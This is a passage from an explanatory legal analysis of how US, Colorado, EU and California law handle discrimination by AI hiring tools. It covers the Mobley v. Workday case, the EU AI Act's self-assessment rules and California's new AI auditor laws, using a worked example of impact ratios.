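A rejected applicant from group B must first identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes a disparity. She could point to the software with its pass mark of 70, which selects 38% of group B and 50% of group A. Chance would produce a gap this wide in only about one in 5,000 samples, so she would probably succeed. With the same rates but only 100 applicants, chance would produce it about one time in four, and she would probably fail. If she can show that the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis, the statute lets her challenge the whole process. That could help her if nobody can say which part of a model caused the gap.

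The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Its best evidence is that 74% of the people the tool selects are qualified, compared with 15% of those it rejects. This is persuasive if the test that defines "qualified" reflects the work, but much less so if the test rewards familiarity with one brand of call-centre software. The employer has the burden of proof, so it loses if the court can't tell whether the test reflects the work.

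Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity. Suppose a revised tool also selected the 24 qualified people in B whom the present one rejects, and changed no other decision. It would select 176 of the 400 applicants from B, raising the impact ratio to 0.88, and the employer would get more staff who are qualified. But the applicant has to show that such a tool exists, and she may not have the data or money to do that. She can't propose a lower cut-off for B alone, because Title VII forbids different cut-offs by race or sex.

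The tool's equal error rates therefore don't prevent a case, though they may help the employer defend one. If the applicant wins, the court can order the employer to change the practice and pay lost wages. Under federal law, the applicant can recover punitive damages and compensation for distress only if the discrimination was intentional.

### Can applicants sue the developer?

Most rejected applicants don't know anyone's selection rate. Derek Mobley knew only that employers using Workday's software kept turning him down. He sued the software company itself, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

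In July 2024 a federal court in California let Mobley's disparate-impact claims against Workday proceed. According to Law and the Workplace, the court relied on the "sheer number of rejections", their timing and Mobley's allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data. Together these made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. Mobley would need to show far more to win, but an applicant who gets past this stage can demand the other side's records.

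Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and that the discrimination statutes didn't apply to it. According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it was an agent of the employers, performing traditional functions such as screening and rejecting applicants. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that an employment agency can be liable for refusing to refer people to employers, while an agent can be liable for carrying out the employer's own functions. On this reasoning, a developer whose tool rejects people automatically is more exposed to liability than one whose tool just stores their applications.

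The court dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Few applicants could allege that about any developer. Without disparate-impact law, it would be very hard to challenge a tool that excludes a group by accident.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to represent applicants aged 40 or over who join the age claim, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive says two federal appeals courts agree. Freeman Mathis & Gary report that in June 2026 the court let Mobley pursue the theory that the software relies on proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment.

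Under these rulings from one trial court, a developer may have to defend its tool against claims by applicants who never dealt with the developer directly. The employers that used the tool can also be liable. The court did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates.

### The federal government's retreat

In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). A year later President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts". Chang (2026) notes that the order also tells agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact provisions, expressly including those in Title VII. The Justice Department's opinion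 of June 2026 and the commission's decision in December to rescind its selection guidelines moved federal policy further away from disparate-impact liability.

A president can't repeal a statute, so private applicants can still sue. But the retreat leaves them to collect the evidence themselves. The commission can investigate an employer and demand its records without going to trial, while an applicant must first get a lawsuit past a motion to dismiss. The rescinded guidelines had also called on employers to record how their selection procedures affected each sex and racial group, and an employer that stops keeping those records will be harder to sue.

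The order's stated reason was that fear of lawsuits forces employers into racial balancing. This concern has some basis, since an employer can always make selection rates match by choosing carelessly from one group. However, Title VII doesn't require equal rates if the employer can show that its test is necessary for the job. The pressure to balance is strongest on employers that can't show this, either because the test is poor or they can't afford a study.

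Workday has tried to use this change in court. According to HR Dive, the company argued that an earlier ruling in favour of older applicants should no longer stand after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The theory that Workday is an agent seems less vulnerable, because Title VII itself defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. New York and New Jersey have also taken recent measures on disparate impact, which Law360 contrasts with the federal order.

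### Colorado replaces a duty of care with disclosure

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, was meant to prevent harm that a lawsuit can address only afterwards. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would have needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments, and would have had to tell the state attorney general if they discovered discrimination. A company that did what the act prescribed would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted that presumption.

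The Colorado AI Act never took effect. It was due to apply from 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the attorney general had said he would not enforce it that summer. In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

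The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments. It covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome. It therefore covers our hiring tool even if recruiters treat the score as one of several equal factors, though treating it that way could be enough to put the tool outside New York City's law.

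The developer must give each deployer:

- the tool's intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them
- the tool's known limitations and risks
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- notice of any update likely to affect the results or the intended use

The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the decision and the tool's part in it, and explain how to request more information, including the tool's name, version and developer and the kinds of personal data it used. The applicant can have factual errors in her data corrected, but not the score itself. She can also ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overrule the decision. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not just defer to the software. The employer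 has to offer this review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable".

Both companies must keep records for at least three years. The developer's records must include version identifiers, change logs and the notices it sent. The employer must keep whatever is reasonably necessary to show that it complied, which may include version identifiers and change logs. With these records, our employer could not answer every finding by saying that it had since changed the software.

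The law does not require either company to calculate a selection rate or an error rate for any group. Our employer could keep all the records this law requires without discovering its ratio of 0.76. Rejected applicants would know which version turned them down, but not whether it turns down their group more often.

#### Critics and supporters

Businesses objected to the 2024 act's broad risk-management and assessment duties, as Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports. The act's "reasonable care" standard was also vague. A small employer would have had to guess which fairness criterion to test and how large a gap was acceptable, and the attorney general would have judged those choices later. Polis had signed the act with reservations, partly because it regulated results regardless of intent.

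Supporters of the 2024 act can reply that a company can't take care to prevent what it never measures. An impact assessment would at least have given the attorney general a document to request. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include Workday, told a California senator in August 2026 that it supports requiring both risk-management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk AI. Colorado had dropped much the same duties three months earlier. BSA was arguing against third-party audits, so it may have been choosing the lesser burden.

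The replacement gives individuals useful rights, and an explanation or a human review may help a particular applicant more than an assessment in a company's files would. But enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, and until 2030 the office must usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

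### Who pays under the Colorado law

The new Colorado law also divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws. The developer is liable only if the tool influenced the decision and the employer used it in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

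Suppose our employer's recruiters strike 24 qualified applicants from group B off the tool's list. That leaves 128 of B's 400 applicants and lowers the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.64. B would need 200 to match A's rate of 50%, so it is 72 short. The software accounts for 48 of those and the recruiters for 24. If a court found the whole gap unlawful, awarded $300,000 and divided fault in the same proportions, the developer would owe $200,000 and the employer $100,000. A court could divide fault differently, because fault also depends on what each company knew and could have done.

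Software contracts often settle such questions in advance by having one company promise to cover the other's losses. Colorado law now voids such a promise if it protects a company from damages for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. Even if our employer had agreed to pay all discrimination claims, the developer would still have to pay its $200,000. Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately. A developer can still insure against the risk, but can't simply pass it to a weaker customer.

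The documents that the developer must supply can also determine who is liable. If the developer had stated that the tool should never reject anyone without human review, and our employer rejected people automatically, the developer could argue that it had not intended that use. Developers therefore have a reason to describe their tools' uses narrowly. But a narrow description in the manual doesn't protect a developer whose sales team promotes a use the manual excludes, because marketing a use is enough to make the developer answerable for it.

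Complying with the new law is not a defence to a discrimination claim. A rejected applicant who sues must still prove her case under the older statutes, and the employer's files may contain no figures broken down by group.

### Conformity under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most duties on the developer, before anyone uses the system. Under Article 2, it applies to developers that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The developer of a hiring tool must manage risks, check its data for bias, document the tool, design it so that people can oversee it, run a quality management system, declare that the tool complies, and monitor it after sale.

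The deployer's duties are lighter. Our employer would have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep its logs. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell staff and applicants that it uses the tool. Public bodies and some other deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but a private call-centre company usually would not have to.

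A deployer legally becomes the developer if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one, or gives a system a new high-risk purpose. If our employer retrained the tool on its own staff records in a way the developer had not foreseen in its assessment, the employer could take on the developer's duties, including showing that the tool complies.

#### The developer checks itself

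For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the developer carries out the assessment itself, and no outsider has to agree with the result. The act's procedure, reprinted in DATUREX's *Annex VI*, has three steps. The developer verifies that its quality management system meets the act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies, and verifies that the design process and monitoring plans match the documentation.

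According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers of biometric systems must choose between self-assessment, called internal control, and a procedure that involves an outside assessor, called a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and other high-risk uses. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm to fundamental rights and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

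If prEN 18283 becomes a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it will be presumed to comply, and a regulator who doubts the developer's bias claim will have to rebut that presumption. A developer that doesn't follow the standard will have to show that its own approach is good enough. The draft lets the developer choose the metric, so a developer that benefits from the presumption also chooses much of what it has to prove.

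There are good reasons for self-assessment. The developer knows the system best, and there may not be enough competent assessors to examine every hiring tool in Europe. The developer also risks fines under the act for breaching these duties, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. But the fines go to the state. A rejected applicant can complain to the regulator and ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, but she generally has to sue under other laws to get compensation.

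#### The delay to December 2027

None of these duties applies to hiring tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory and assessment bodies, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

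The explanation is reasonable, since developers can hardly follow a bias standard that is still a draft. The law therefore depends heavily on the standards bodies. The effects will last beyond 2027, because the act generally covers systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Our employer could keep using version 3.2 for years without the developer's duties for high-risk systems applying to it.

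#### Article 4a and sensitive data

The same amendments address a recurring problem in auditing AI systems, which is that the auditor often doesn't know who belongs to which group. European data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive information, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. These restrictions don't cover sex or age, so an employer could already test for differences between men and women more easily than between ethnic groups.

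The original AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The new Article 4a extends this to deployers of high-risk systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems and models, because, according to the preamble, deployers' actions can cause bias too. The developer never sees the changes that our employer's recruiters make to the list, but Article 4a could give the employer a legal basis for using applicants' ethnicity to check those changes for bias.

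Article 4a permits this but does not require it. The employer still has to show that the data are strictly necessary, and applicants may decline to answer. As enacted in 2024, the safeguards forbade giving other parties access to the sensitive data and required the company to delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended. The preamble to the amendments keeps the same conditions. These conditions protect applicants from misuse of their data, but an outside auditor who arrives a year later may find a report of the test without the data behind it. To keep such a claim auditable, a company might have to bring in the auditor during the test and agree beforehand on how she can lawfully check it.

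### The same tool in Denver and Berlin

Suppose the developer sells version 3.2 to two call-centre companies, one in Denver and one in Berlin, once both new laws apply. Each company has the same 1,000 applicants, and its recruiters strike the same 24 qualified people from group B off the list.

In Berlin, the developer has chosen to test the gap in true positive rates, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. The tool passes, and the presumption applies if the developer has followed a recognised standard. The selection rates of 50% and 38% may never be considered. After the recruiters' changes, the rate for qualified applicants from B is only 60%, but that does not make the developer's test wrong. The employer must answer for how its staff used the tool.

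In Denver, nobody needs to have tested anything. The developer has supplied its documents, and the employer has sent its notices. If a rejected applicant sues over the outcome and obtains the records, the ratio of 0.64 will be central to the case, and nobody has to accept the developer's choice of metric. The developer may have to pay its share even though its tool made no more errors about B than about A.

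| | Berlin | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | The developer must show that the tool meets its chosen criterion | The developer must describe the tool |
| Figure that matters first | True positive rates of 80% and 80% | Selection rates of 50% and 32% |
| Who must act to expose a problem | The developer, then the regulator | The rejected applicant |
| Who answers for the recruiters' changes | The employer | The employer |
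| Who answers for the software's results | The developer, if the tool falls outside its stated tolerance | The developer and the employer, according to fault |

The German applicant can also sue for discrimination. Under EU equality law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The Dutch equality body applied this rule when it found against Meta. The developer's technical file would be useful evidence for the employer but would not settle the case, because it concerns a different question. European applicants may therefore have both a preventive check and a lawsuit available, while Colorado's lawmakers gave up most of their preventive check.

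### Who answers for the auditor?

All these regimes could make more use of independent auditors, but auditors can also be wrong. In September 2026 California enacted two laws that begin to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The state had never required independent AI audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft.

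The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. They may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the results. The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit".

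#### Is a fairness audit covered?

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" that are implemented for an AI system and necessary to comply with state law. The definition doesn't mention fairness, bias or discrimination. But California's employment law forbids discrimination, including disparate impact, so an audit of our employer's procedure for monitoring its impact ratio probably counts. An employer could object that the law forbids a result without making any particular procedure "necessary". Under state regulations, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. This suggests that testing is wise but does not clearly make it compulsory.

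An auditor who only calculates the ratio of 0.76 from the records is a harder case, because she has assessed the tool's results and not the employer's controls. The draft that the Assembly committee analysed in July was clearer, because it covered any audit that checked whether an AI system complied with state law. The final wording could leave the most informative kind of fairness audit outside the register, unless the agency or a court reads it broadly. Journalists and campaigners who investigate on their own behalf also seem to fall outside it, because the register is for people who assess AI systems "on behalf of a third party". That is probably for the best, as ProPublica and Global Witness would have gained little from having to register.

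#### What happens after a bad audit

The auditor in the earlier example received records for men only and could honestly report that the tool passed the four-fifths rule. If her work were a covered audit, AB 1405 would require her to report any material gaps in the evidence, including the missing records for women if she knew about them. She could not audit a system she had helped design or look for a job with the employer during the audit, and she would have to keep the documents for ten years.

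If the auditor broke these rules, the agency could refer her to the attorney general and, after giving her a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, remove her from the register. For licensed accountants, the state accountancy board would investigate instead. AB 1405 itself lists no other sanctions and sets no compensation for people harmed by a bad audit. The employer might sue her for breach of contract, but in this example the employer supplied the incomplete records. The rejected women would normally have to sue the employer. They might not learn of the audit, since the law requires the auditor to give her report to the company but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

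Under SB 813, an audit that follows a standard "identified" under the law is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from AI. If our employer showed the court its favourable report, the applicants could still show that the audit left out half the people who applied. The rule seems sensible, because a careful audit deserves some weight, but a company could buy immunity if audits were conclusive.

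BSA objects that the law doesn't explain who identifies the standards or how a court should tell which one applies. It also fears that voluntary audits will become compulsory in practice, because companies will want one in case they are sued. BSA asked the legislature to specify that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove negligence, but the law provides only that failure to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a flexible, voluntary framework that follows a recommendation by the governor's expert panel.

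BSA's strongest point is that California is designating auditors before deciding which AI systems need an audit or what an audit should examine. For fairness, this leaves the company and its auditor to make the most important choices in their contract. Our employer could hire a registered, independent and competent auditor and ask her to check everything except the selection rates.
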